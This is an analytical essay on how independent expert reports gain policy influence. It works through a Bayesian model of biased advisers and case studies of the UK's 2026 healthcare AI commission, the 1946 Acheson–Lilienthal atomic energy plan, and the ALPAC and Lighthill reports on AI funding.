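# Independent expert reports on economic and technology policy: what gives them influence, and how one on advanced AI could be designed

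## What an expert report can do, and how its influence is measured

An expert report is a published analysis that a public authority asks outsiders to write. It may include recommendations. Governments have ordered such reports on atomic energy, embryo research, pensions and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many have no identifiable effect. A few make advice hard to ignore, even when people well placed to block it stand to lose money, votes or power.

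### The forms

In a single-author review, the sponsor (the person or body that commissions and receives the report) asks one named expert to write it with borrowed staff and sign it. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness is an example. This kind of review is quick, and it can keep to one line of argument because the author has no co-authors to persuade. But its authority depends entirely on the author's reputation, and critics have only one person to discredit.

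A commission of inquiry relies on a chair and several members rather than a single author. The sponsor usually picks them to cover the main professions or camps. They take evidence, argue, and try to agree on a text they can all sign. This is slow and tends to make the wording less direct. But when known opponents sign the same report, a minister learns roughly what their camps would tolerate, which a single author can't show.

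A legislature creates a statutory commission by passing an act, which typically sets the commission's size, task and deadline and often divides the appointments between parties. A minister who regrets the commission cannot simply close it. The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI this way in 2018.

A scientific assessment summarizes evidence without recommending policy. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are the familiar example, and the International AI Safety Report is a more recent one. Leaving out recommendations means giving up the chance to tell governments what to do, but it means that governments that would never agree on a policy can all accept the findings.

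Names are a poor guide to any of this. Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise the agency. Although its name suggests a statutory body, the commission is an "expert, non-statutory advisory body", according to the MHRA's web page of the same name.

### Why governments ask

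*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), by Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, distinguishes seven senses in which officials "use" research. In the textbook sense, they have a goal, lack a fact, and commission someone to find it. Weiss thought this was rare. More often, she argued, ideas from research gradually change how officials think over years, until nobody remembers where the ideas came from. She called this enlightenment. She also described a political use, in which people who have already made up their minds use research to support their position, and a tactical use, in which the content hardly matters, as when an agency under pressure to act answers that a study is under way.

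Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Union, distinguishes three functions of expert knowledge in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). The first is instrumental, where knowledge improves decisions. The other two are symbolic. Expertise can legitimise an organisation by showing that it makes decisions on good grounds, and it can substantiate a particular policy against rivals who want a different one. The distinction matters when judging a sponsor's motives, because an organisation seeking legitimacy needs people to see it consulting experts but has much less need to absorb what they say.

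Governments also ask experts to settle questions that their own members cannot agree on. When a cabinet or coalition is split, both sides may prefer losing to a respected outsider over losing to each other. This can look exactly like delay, and the government may also want delay. Its motives can change too, since a report that one minister ordered to put off a decision may reach a successor who wants to act.

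A report's remit is usually better evidence of motive than its announcement. The page that accompanied the final report of the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives the commission's mission as helping patients benefit from safe and effective AI, while also supporting the government's ambition to make the National Health Service (NHS) the most AI-enabled health system in the world and attracting investment. The commission could therefore discuss how to regulate AI, but not really whether the NHS should adopt it on a large scale. In the report's foreword, the two doctors who chaired the work wrote that they had heard no "debate about whether AI should be used in healthcare", only about how. That may be a fair account of public opinion, but it also fitted the remit. In Boswell's terms, the commission was there both to learn and to substantiate.

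### Independence, convening power and political backing

Three conditions recur in explanations of why a report mattered: independence, convening power and political backing. Independence is the authors' freedom to reach conclusions that the sponsor, the parties or the affected industries dislike. It depends on who appoints the authors, who pays the secretariat, who can delay publication, and whether the authors need another job from the same people. Convening power is the ability to get decision-makers, experts and opponents to meet, give evidence and respond. Political backing is support from office-holders who can act on the report. They can give it when they commission the work, and give or withhold it again after delivery, when they can see what the recommendations would cost.

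A sponsor's backing tends to reduce a report's independence, because the sponsor best able to act on the report's recommendations also has the most to lose from an unwelcome conclusion. That sponsor therefore has the strongest motive to choose a sympathetic chair and write a narrow remit. A sponsor with nothing at stake will not interfere with the authors, but it will not act on their report either. Convening the interested parties also puts independence at risk, because the firms that know most about a technology are the ones that the resulting rules would bind.

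The healthcare commission had plenty of backing and convening power. The science secretary, Liz Kendall, promised in the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that it would put Britain in the lead in making the technology safely available. Its members included people from Google and Microsoft, according to HTN's *National commission launched to tackle regulatory challenges* (2025). More than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public contributed to the recommendations, by the chair's count in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Ministers and the MHRA call the commission independent, and its report includes an annex of members' declared interests. But the MHRA, the regulator that set up the commission, also published its report and then the government's reply. An outsider has little basis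 for judging whether the members would have felt free to tell the MHRA something it did not want to hear, though none of this means that anyone pressured them.

### Why the adviser's leanings matter

Randall Calvert, an American political scientist, showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision-maker can do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, provided the bias is known and runs in the right direction. Advice is worth having only if it might change the decision. Someone who already leans against an option learns a lot when an adviser who shares that doubt recommends it.

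Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a minister thinks a costly reform has a 30% chance of being worthwhile, which is odds of 3 to 7. An endorsement multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often the adviser endorses good reforms to how often they endorse bad ones. An ally who endorses 90% of good reforms and 70% of bad ones has a ratio of 9/7, which raises the odds to 27 to 49, or about 36%. A neutral expert who endorses 80% of good reforms and 20% of bad ones has a ratio of 4, which raises them to 12 to 7, or about 63%. A known sceptic who endorses 50% of good reforms and 5% of bad ones has a ratio of 10, which raises them to 30 to 7, or about 81%.

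| Adviser | Endorses if good | Endorses if bad | Overall chance of endorsement | Minister's belief after endorsement | Minister's belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 90% | 70% | 76% | 35.5% | 12.5% |
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 38% | 63.2% | 9.7% |
| Known sceptic | 50% | 5% | 18.5% | 81.1% | 18.4% |

If the minister will go ahead only at better than even odds, the ally is useless, because neither answer would change the decision. The sceptic's endorsement would change it, but the sceptic endorses less than a fifth of reforms and rejects half of the good ones. Whether the sceptic is still more useful than the neutral expert depends on how much harm bad reforms do. If 30 of 100 such reforms are good, and each good one counts as a gain of 1 and each bad one as a loss of 1, following the neutral expert means adopting 24 good and 14 bad reforms, for a net gain of 10.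 Following the sceptic means adopting 15 good and 3.5 bad, for a net gain of 11.5. If a bad reform counts as a loss of only 0.5, the neutral expert does better, with a net gain of 17 against 13.25. The case for the sceptic is therefore strongest when a mistake would do the most harm, which is also when ministers tend to want political cover from their allies.

This picture leaves out several things. It has the minister deciding alone, but voters, a finance ministry, a legislature and often an industry can block real ministers even after a report has convinced them. These other audiences may also disagree about who counts as a sceptic, so a chair whose support surprises the governing party may look to the opposition like a longtime ally of the government. The sponsor also chooses the adviser. A minister who privately sounds out a well-known doubter, and appoints that person only after hearing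 something encouraging, has made endorsement more likely in good and bad cases alike. This moves the ratio closer to 1, so anyone who suspects such a conversation should give the endorsement less weight. Finally, reports are seldom a simple yes or no, and they can introduce an option that nobody had put to the minister before.

### Five measures of influence

People who call a report influential may mean any of five things.

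Attention is coverage, citation and comment, and it takes little effort to give. The healthcare commission reported on 10 September 2026, and the body that investigates patient-safety failures in England welcomed the report online the same morning. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026) quoted the body's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, who praised the recommendations and said that her investigators would consider them in their own inquiry into voice-transcription tools in hospitals.

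Agenda influence is stronger. It means that people with power take up a question they had been leaving alone, or start to discuss it in the report's terms. It includes Weiss's enlightenment, and it is the measure that anyone who checks only the first year is most likely to miss.

Acceptance is a government's statement that it agrees with a recommendation. Implementation is what the government then carries out, and the measured rate depends heavily on how recommendations are counted, as the competing tallies for the Draghi report illustrate. A government that carried out forty easy recommendations out of 44 and dropped the four expensive ones would score 91%. Statistical studies of commissions face this problem repeatedly. Effect is the change in the world that the recommendation was meant to produce. In healthcare, that would mean useful tools reaching patients sooner or fewer patients coming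 to harm, and it may take years to show up in any data.

### Forty-four acceptances

The healthcare commission is an unusually clear example of the gap between a government accepting recommendations and implementing them. AI already helps NHS staff spot strokes and skin cancers, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission's central conclusion was that regulators should assess and monitor AI devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single test before sale. Its 119-page report made 44 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, less than four weeks after publication. The chair, the eye surgeon Alastair Denniston, told Healthcare Today that he was "delighted" and that the government had listened.

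The 42-page reply contains "initial next steps" for every recommendation, in the wording of the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Firm dates are scarcer. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock, the regulator's sandbox for testing AI devices under supervision, opened on the day of the response, and the MHRA was to select the first entrants in November 2026.
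- Draft guidance on how manufacturers may change an AI device after it is on the market was due "by December 2026".
- A consultation on which software counts as a medical device, and in which risk class, is to begin in 2027. This was the commission's first recommendation.
- A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

By early December 2026 the first of these had happened in part. The MHRA held its webinar for applicants on 22 October, but on 20 November its *AI Airlock* page still showed the call for applications and listed no participants. There was no public sign of the draft guidance, though the regulator still had a few weeks if "by December" is read generously. Two months is a short time, and nobody has broken a promise. But the government agreed to 44 things about half a year before it plans to state who will do each of them and when,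 so an implementation rate can't yet be calculated.

An earlier exchange on the same subject shows that a government can "accept" a recommendation when it means to carry it out, when it believes it is already doing so, or when it has decided for now not to do all of it. The Regulatory Horizons Council, another group of outside experts, had made 15 recommendations on AI in medical devices. The health minister Baroness Merron (2025) replied in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, so late that, as she noted, generative AI had emerged in the meantime. She accepted ten recommendations outright and five "in principle", and rejected none. The council had asked for a long-term funding commitment for the regulator, which Merron accepted in principle, pointing to a £1 million pilot. She accepted outright a call to strengthen the regulator's capacity, to be met "within existing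 resources". She replied that existing law already covered a proposal to make manufacturers provide evidence that they had dealt with bias and poor generalisation. The council also wanted a public register of every AI device with a plain-English statement of its purpose. The government accepted this in principle but said it was "unable to implement it in full at this time".

### Would it have happened anyway?

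Suppose that by 2028 the MHRA has delivered everything on its list. Would the commission have caused it?

There is good reason for doubt, because most of the dated commitments were in the regulator's own plans years earlier. The June 2023 version of the MHRA's *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap* already included plans for guidance on what qualifies as a medical device, on risk classes and on managing changes to software. It also included an "airlock process" that would let some products reach patients early, under heightened monitoring, while their makers gathered real-world evidence. The 2026 response includes a promise to explore a very similar scheme, staged authorisation, which would let promising tools into the NHS early, under close supervision, while further evidence comes in.

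The sandbox opened in 2024 and had tested 11 companies' products before the commission reported. Digital Health covered the funding for its expansion in *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* while the commission was still at work. In May 2026, four months before the report, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations for medical devices. These would let a manufacturer get a plan of future software changes approved in advance and then make them without full recertification, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*. The commission's signature idea, the "whole product lifecycle", had earlier been one of the themes under which Merron answered the Regulatory Horizons Council, and she wrote that reform already in progress was "aligned with most" of what the council wanted.

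According to the MHRA, lessons from the sandbox also informed the commission, whose recommendations now shape the sandbox's next phase. When a regulator supplies evidence to its own advisers and then agrees with them, it may be learning from them, or they may be repeating its own views.

A government's acceptance of a report's recommendations is evidence of influence only to the extent that acceptance is more likely when the report has changed minds than when it has not. A government that has already planned most of the reforms will accept them either way, so its acceptance of all 44 recommendations is very weak evidence that the report had influence. This problem is common because governments often appoint commissions when they are ready to act.

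The commission may still have sped up the work and given it political cover. The plan from 2023 was still only a plan in 2026, and a public report that ministers answer by name can give stalled work higher priority. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that in October the MHRA used the commission's 44 recommendations as part of its case for lifecycle regulation when presenting to American device-makers. Speed and political cover are real contributions, but they are hard to establish without knowing what the timetable would have been otherwise.

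Better evidence comes from cases where the report differs from the sponsor's earlier position. A minister might do something they had previously refused to do, or the law might contain a detail that first appeared in the report. Another test is a comparison with a similar country that faced the same problem but did not commission a report. The spring 2027 roadmap will be the first real opportunity to look for such evidence of the healthcare commission's influence. Guidance on software changes would prove little, since it was coming anyway. A legal duty to publish what each AI device is for would be stronger evidence, because in March 2025 the government had no plans to impose one.

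## The Acheson–Lilienthal report on atomic energy, 1946

In March 1946 five American consultants advised their government to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb in stages and to let an international agency own the world's uranium. Within three months a version of their plan was official American policy. Few expert reports have won such quick acceptance for an idea that required such a large sacrifice. But by the end of the year the plan had stalled at the United Nations, and it was never carried out.

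### Seven weeks' work

In late 1945 the United States, Britain, Canada and then the Soviet Union agreed that the new United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, needed a position to take there. On 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". Its members included the senior science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Byrnes also wanted to keep atomic policy inside the State Department and away from Congress.

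The committee decided at its first meeting that it could not discuss safeguards without an overall plan, and on 23 January it gave a board of consultants the job of producing one. Groves had wanted a panel of his own advisers instead. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and flood-control agency, chaired the board. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and then did most of the drafting.

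The consultants worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium, and Los Alamos, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. They had expected only to list options, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. But within a month the five men, who had been "far apart at the outset", agreed on the essentials of a single plan, as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

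Acheson's committee went through two drafts with the consultants and asked for changes. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, writes that the report took a step-by-step approach because the committee insisted on it. The whole committee, including Groves, then sent the report to Byrnes with warm praise. In January Groves had told Congress that without an enforceable world agreement America "must have the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. By Calvert's reasoning, an endorsement from such a sceptic should count for a lot, but Groves gave up very little by signing the covering letter, because it left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

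### Why inspection would not be enough

The plan Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945 relied on sharing scientific information and then inspecting national facilities. The consultants also started from inspection, but unanimously concluded that it could not work alone.

A country that wants atomic power and a country that wants a bomb take nearly the same steps. Both mine uranium, then either concentrate its rarer form, uranium-235, or run the uranium in a reactor to make plutonium. A government that had promised not to build bombs could therefore legally do most of the work needed to build one, and an inspector would have to judge what it intended to do with the material.

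Inspectors would have to cover every stage, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One estimate was that a single diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 of them. They would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists and probably even students were working. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people this able would want a job that was mostly policing. They also expected foreigners asking questions in mines and factories to cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere.

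The Acheson–Lilienthal report gave the most weight to national rivalry. If every country could own plants that it could quickly convert to making weapons, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme. Hiring more inspectors would not remove that incentive.

### Owning the dangerous steps

The consultants also based their solution on the physics. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be turned into explosive material too, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of either occurred only under special conditions. An agency that controlled uranium would therefore control the one material required to make any atomic bomb.

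The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into a weapon. The Authority would run all dangerous activities itself. Countries and firms could do the rest, mostly under licence.

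| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium; making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Yields bomb material, at most after minor changes |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It must learn of new dangers first |
| Use of radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Countries and firms | No use in weapons |
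| Small research reactors | Countries and firms, under licence | Too little material for a bomb, even if someone pooled the fuel of many |
| Power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Countries and firms, under licence, with some supervision | Turning diverted fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

Denaturing meant mixing the fuel with another isotope so that it still worked in a reactor but would not work in a bomb without a difficult separation. The consultants called the power reactors a marginal case. They also calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so the Authority would produce roughly half of all atomic power.

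This division made cheating much easier to detect. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any national mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. If countries could mine uranium too, finding a mine would give an inspector almost no evidence of cheating. The Authority would still inspect, chiefly for hidden mining, but its staff would also run reactors and laboratories, which would keep them up to date and give able people a reason to join.

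A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not think guards could prevent this. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the major countries, so that a seizure would clearly warn the others, which would have facilities of their own to fall back on. The plan would therefore give other governments time to respond, but it left them to decide how.

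The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and the consultants left the timetable to negotiators. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

### What the authors could see

The consultants reported "unlimited access to the entire range of facts and activities" that they needed. They read unpublished assessments of inspection, atomic power and which secrets the government could safely release, and they said this access led them to move from listing options to recommending a plan. Few people in government were so well informed. Groves had kept the bomb figures from the military planners who, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, drew up a war plan in January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs. The country had only about seven at the end of that year.

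But secrecy also meant that few people could check the reasoning before publication, and denaturing was a weak point. The State Department published the report on 28 March. According to a press release, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public questions about denaturing had become pressing enough by 9 April that Groves had convened leading Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it gave. The consultants had warned that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, and that the line between safe and dangerous would move. Still, their case for leaving power reactors in national hands relied heavily on denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that this was misguided and that the consultants could plausibly have foreseen it. A review by more scientists with security clearance might have caught the problem earlier.

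The report's other technical premise, that uranium was scarce, lasted only a little longer. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was more abundant than the consultants believed, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article for a Los Alamos journal.

The consultants' access also covered only American secrets. They could not say how much American disclosures would help a rival, because they knew nothing of the rival's plans or progress. Their clearances gave them no way to know whether the Soviet government would ever accept the plan. A panel on AI with access to classified and company information in one country would have a similar gap in its knowledge.

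### Baruch takes over

Byrnes released the report "not as a statement of policy" but as a basis for discussion. By then, responsibility for the plan had passed to Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier who had advised presidents of both parties. President Truman had named him the American representative on the UN commission on 18 March, the day after Acheson signed the covering letter.

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him. Byrnes had offended powerful senators a few months earlier by keeping them out of atomic diplomacy, and many Americans feared the government would give away the "secret" of the bomb. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had pledged in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

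Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He resented its publication and got assurances that his own views would count. He asked the consultants and Acheson's committee to stay on, but they declined. Wu reports that this was partly because they wanted to remain free to oppose him. Baruch's own team consisted mostly of business associates who knew little about atomic energy. One of them, John Hancock, complained that scientists "carry over their inelasticity" into international affairs.

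On 14 June Baruch told the commission that it had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His plan kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. It also added sanctions for any country that broke the rules, for instance by possessing a bomb, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to stop them.

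Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse anyway, and as the commerce secretary Henry Wallace pointed out, the other countries could then act without the Council, including by going to war. Baruch's clause against the veto therefore added little enforcement, but it threatened the Soviet government's main protection in a body where the United States and its allies outnumbered it. Baruch also praised the clause so loudly in public that he left himself little room to drop it.

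A report can lose its backing between delivery and use, as this one did. Acheson and Byrnes had supported the consultants' plan, but the job of carrying it through went to Baruch, who had taken no part in writing it and wanted the proposal to be recognisably his own. The consultants had no role after delivery and turned one down when Baruch offered it, so the people who best understood how the parts of the plan depended on each other were not involved when it changed.

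Even so, the report had influenced policy. In December 1945 the United States supported information-sharing and inspection. By June 1946 it supported an international authority that would own or manage dangerous activities, an idea it had taken from the report.

### Deadlock at the United Nations

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a different sequence. Countries would first sign a convention banning the making and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, committees would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. The Americans saw this as disarming before anyone could look for hidden bombs, and the Soviets saw Baruch's plan as opening their country to foreigners while America went on making bombs. In July Gromyko said his government could not accept the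 American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

The commission's scientists made more progress than its diplomats. They relied mostly on American material, including the consultants' report, and found no scientific reason to think effective control was technologically impossible. The Soviet member called that conclusion "hypothetical and conditional" because it rested on incomplete information.

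On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action, so its abstention amounted to a refusal. Baruch and his staff resigned. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

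### Could any report have succeeded?

Some accounts put much of the blame on Baruch's changes. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the original report but immediately rejected Baruch's version, and quotes Oppenheimer's view that Baruch had offered "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

However, much of what the Soviet side objected to was already in the original report. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why America could go on making bombs through most of the transition, a question the consultants had deliberately left open. Critics also complained that the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States had given up anything comparable. But the consultants had also insisted that control of raw materials come first, and they wanted the Authority's geologists to have the right to return to any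 region. Stalin opposed any foreign missions on Soviet soil. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice, which would have been equally worrying under the original plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Washington was hardly more willing to give up its own. It was sending its soldiers home and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and Groves was telling people that a Soviet bomb was some twenty years away. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Goodwill alone would not have solved the problem of inspection either, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown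 them where to aim if they decided to attack the Soviet programme.

The conflict of interests is the better explanation. Removing any one of Baruch's changes probably would not have led Stalin to sign, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and nobody can test how Stalin would have responded to Oppenheimer's version. Baruch's changes probably did make it harder to find out whether a bargain was possible.

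The consultants share some of the responsibility. They treated designing a workable system and getting countries to agree to it as separate problems, and wrote that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This helped them finish in seven weeks, but it left the most contentious question to whoever negotiated next. Acheson's committee had united Groves and his critics behind one text, but the Senate and the Soviet government, each of which could block the plan, had no part in writing it.

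### Lessons for other technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for what it implies about powerful technologies such as AI. They conclude that when a new technology is frightening, people may seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive, and that support from hard-headed officials is valuable but can vanish quickly. Technical experts can shape policy if they understand politics. In 1946 the scientists were unprepared for Baruch's appointment and had no effective response, partly because they were far from the president's inner circle. Oppenheimer had made such a bad impression on Truman at their first private meeting that Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend time finding political allies, even if their technical work suffers somewhat. But they doubt that better policymaking would have saved international control in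 1946.

They also warn against relying too heavily on a single case, and list ways in which AI differs: private companies develop most of it, it is already in wide economic use, and it would be harder to verify what a country is doing with it. The consultants' plan required a scarce ingredient and a workable distinction between safe and dangerous uses, and even for atomic energy both turned out to be less reliable than the consultants had hoped.

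Later writers disagree about the lessons of this history. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, whom Summerscales interviewed, agrees with Zaidi and Dafoe about the dangers of secrecy and argues that preventing an arms race requires a large international coalition acting in good faith. *Cold War to Code War*, an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for agreements that make it easier for them to do so. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post by Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

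Nuclear history since 1946 gives that last suggestion mixed support. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, monitors nuclear activity without owning the industry, and Summerscales says satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling have made it possible to monitor from a distance, which the consultants had not anticipated. But he also names India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology and then built weapons. The consultants had warned of this danger when they argued that civilian and military programmes follow much the same path.

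## Two reports that cut funding for AI: ALPAC (1966) and Lighthill (1973)

The ALPAC report of 1966 advised three US federal agencies to stop expecting practical results from machine translation. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill told a British research council that the central part of artificial intelligence was failing. The atomic plan of 1946 had needed the consent of the US Senate and the Soviet government, but these funders could act on the advice they received without anyone's consent, by no longer awarding grants. Both fields shrank. The reports are usually said to have caused their collapse, but there is evidence that each funder had doubts before its report arrived.

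### Did the government need machine translation?

For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on using computers to translate foreign texts, mainly Russian. By 1964 they were increasingly worried about the lack of progress, according to Hutchins (2014), a historian of machine translation. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice and paid for the committee it set up. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) points out that two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. Active researchers gave evidence to the committee, but none was a member.

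The committee reasoned that an agency might fund such research because it was challenging science relevant to the agency's mission, or because it could save money or meet a practical need soon. It decided that the agencies' aims were mostly practical, so it studied whether they needed machine translation at all.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that the government had no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation bureau, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The report estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation. The committee was "puzzled" that agencies wanted to spend heavily on mechanizing an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers.

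It then compared the Air Force's system, in which people corrected the computer's output, with ordinary translation:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 (Russian words, without overhead) | Not given |
| Air Force computer, with human editing | $36 (Russian words, without overhead or equipment) | 109 days |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 (Russian words, with overhead) | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
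| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words, with overhead) | 15 days for 50 pages |

English translations usually run longer than the Russian originals, so the bureau's price advantage was somewhat smaller than it looks. But the figure for computer translation left out the cost of the computer.

The machine translations were also poor. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In one test, people read the same Russian physics documents in different translations. With raw computer output they were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output reduced the comprehension gap to 13%. In the earth sciences, editing only reduced the gap from 25% to 23%.

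Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker. It printed samples from four newer systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones were easier to read. But researchers had built the 1954 program to handle only a small set of chosen sentences, and two of the newer systems were still experimental, as Hutchins notes. He also thinks the committee overestimated past spending at $20 million, and that research in the United States had received perhaps $12–13 million. The committee looked only at what American scientists and officials needed translated from Russian, and hardly considered businesses that worked in many languages.

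### What changed after ALPAC

The committee recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and wanted agencies to judge it as science. It also recommended practical improvements to translation, including computer aids. In a West German military trial, translators using conventional reference works had taken 66% longer on average than those with a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text.

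Before publication, the academy's science policy committee feared that agencies would use the report as a reason to cut computational linguistics as well. Its chairman, Harvey Brooks, added a letter with Pierce's estimate that the field deserved $2.5–3 million a year.

Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but he also shows that the decline had begun earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticized by name, received no funding after 1963. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions still working in the field and wrote that the "bloom is now off the rose". A few projects continued for years after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and the University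 of Texas's until 1975.

The committee probably did more than confirm a decision the agencies had already taken. It complained that several agencies were proposing to spend more on machine translation, so it probably prevented some new spending as well as hastening cuts. It also persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, which a disappointed funder could not easily have done alone. In 1984, researchers were still worried enough to hold a conference panel on whether "another ALPAC" might happen to them.

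### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view. The American AI pioneer McCarthy observed in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill was a celebrated expert on fluid dynamics who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, found that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

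The council published his survey with four replies in what is now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** programs that take over particular tasks from people, such as reading printed characters, translating, or working out a chemical's structure from laboratory data.
- **B, building robots:** machines and programs that imitate general human abilities, for instance by stacking blocks or playing chess, without replacing people in any useful job.
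- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had produced respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. Category B was supposed to be a bridge supplying both with ideas, and in his view it had failed. Without the bridge, there was no single field of AI to support. He expected AI to split up over the next twenty-five years as its useful parts grew closer to the industries and sciences that used them.

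### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possible sequences of steps as a program searches further ahead. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further in the same time.

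Programs could avoid most of this work with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which options to try. But people had to supply the rules for each subject, and Lighthill concluded that the intelligence came from those people. Chess programs chose moves with formulas that human players had worked out, and after twenty-five years of research the programs played like experienced club amateurs. He doubted that the approach could ever cover a broad range of knowledge.

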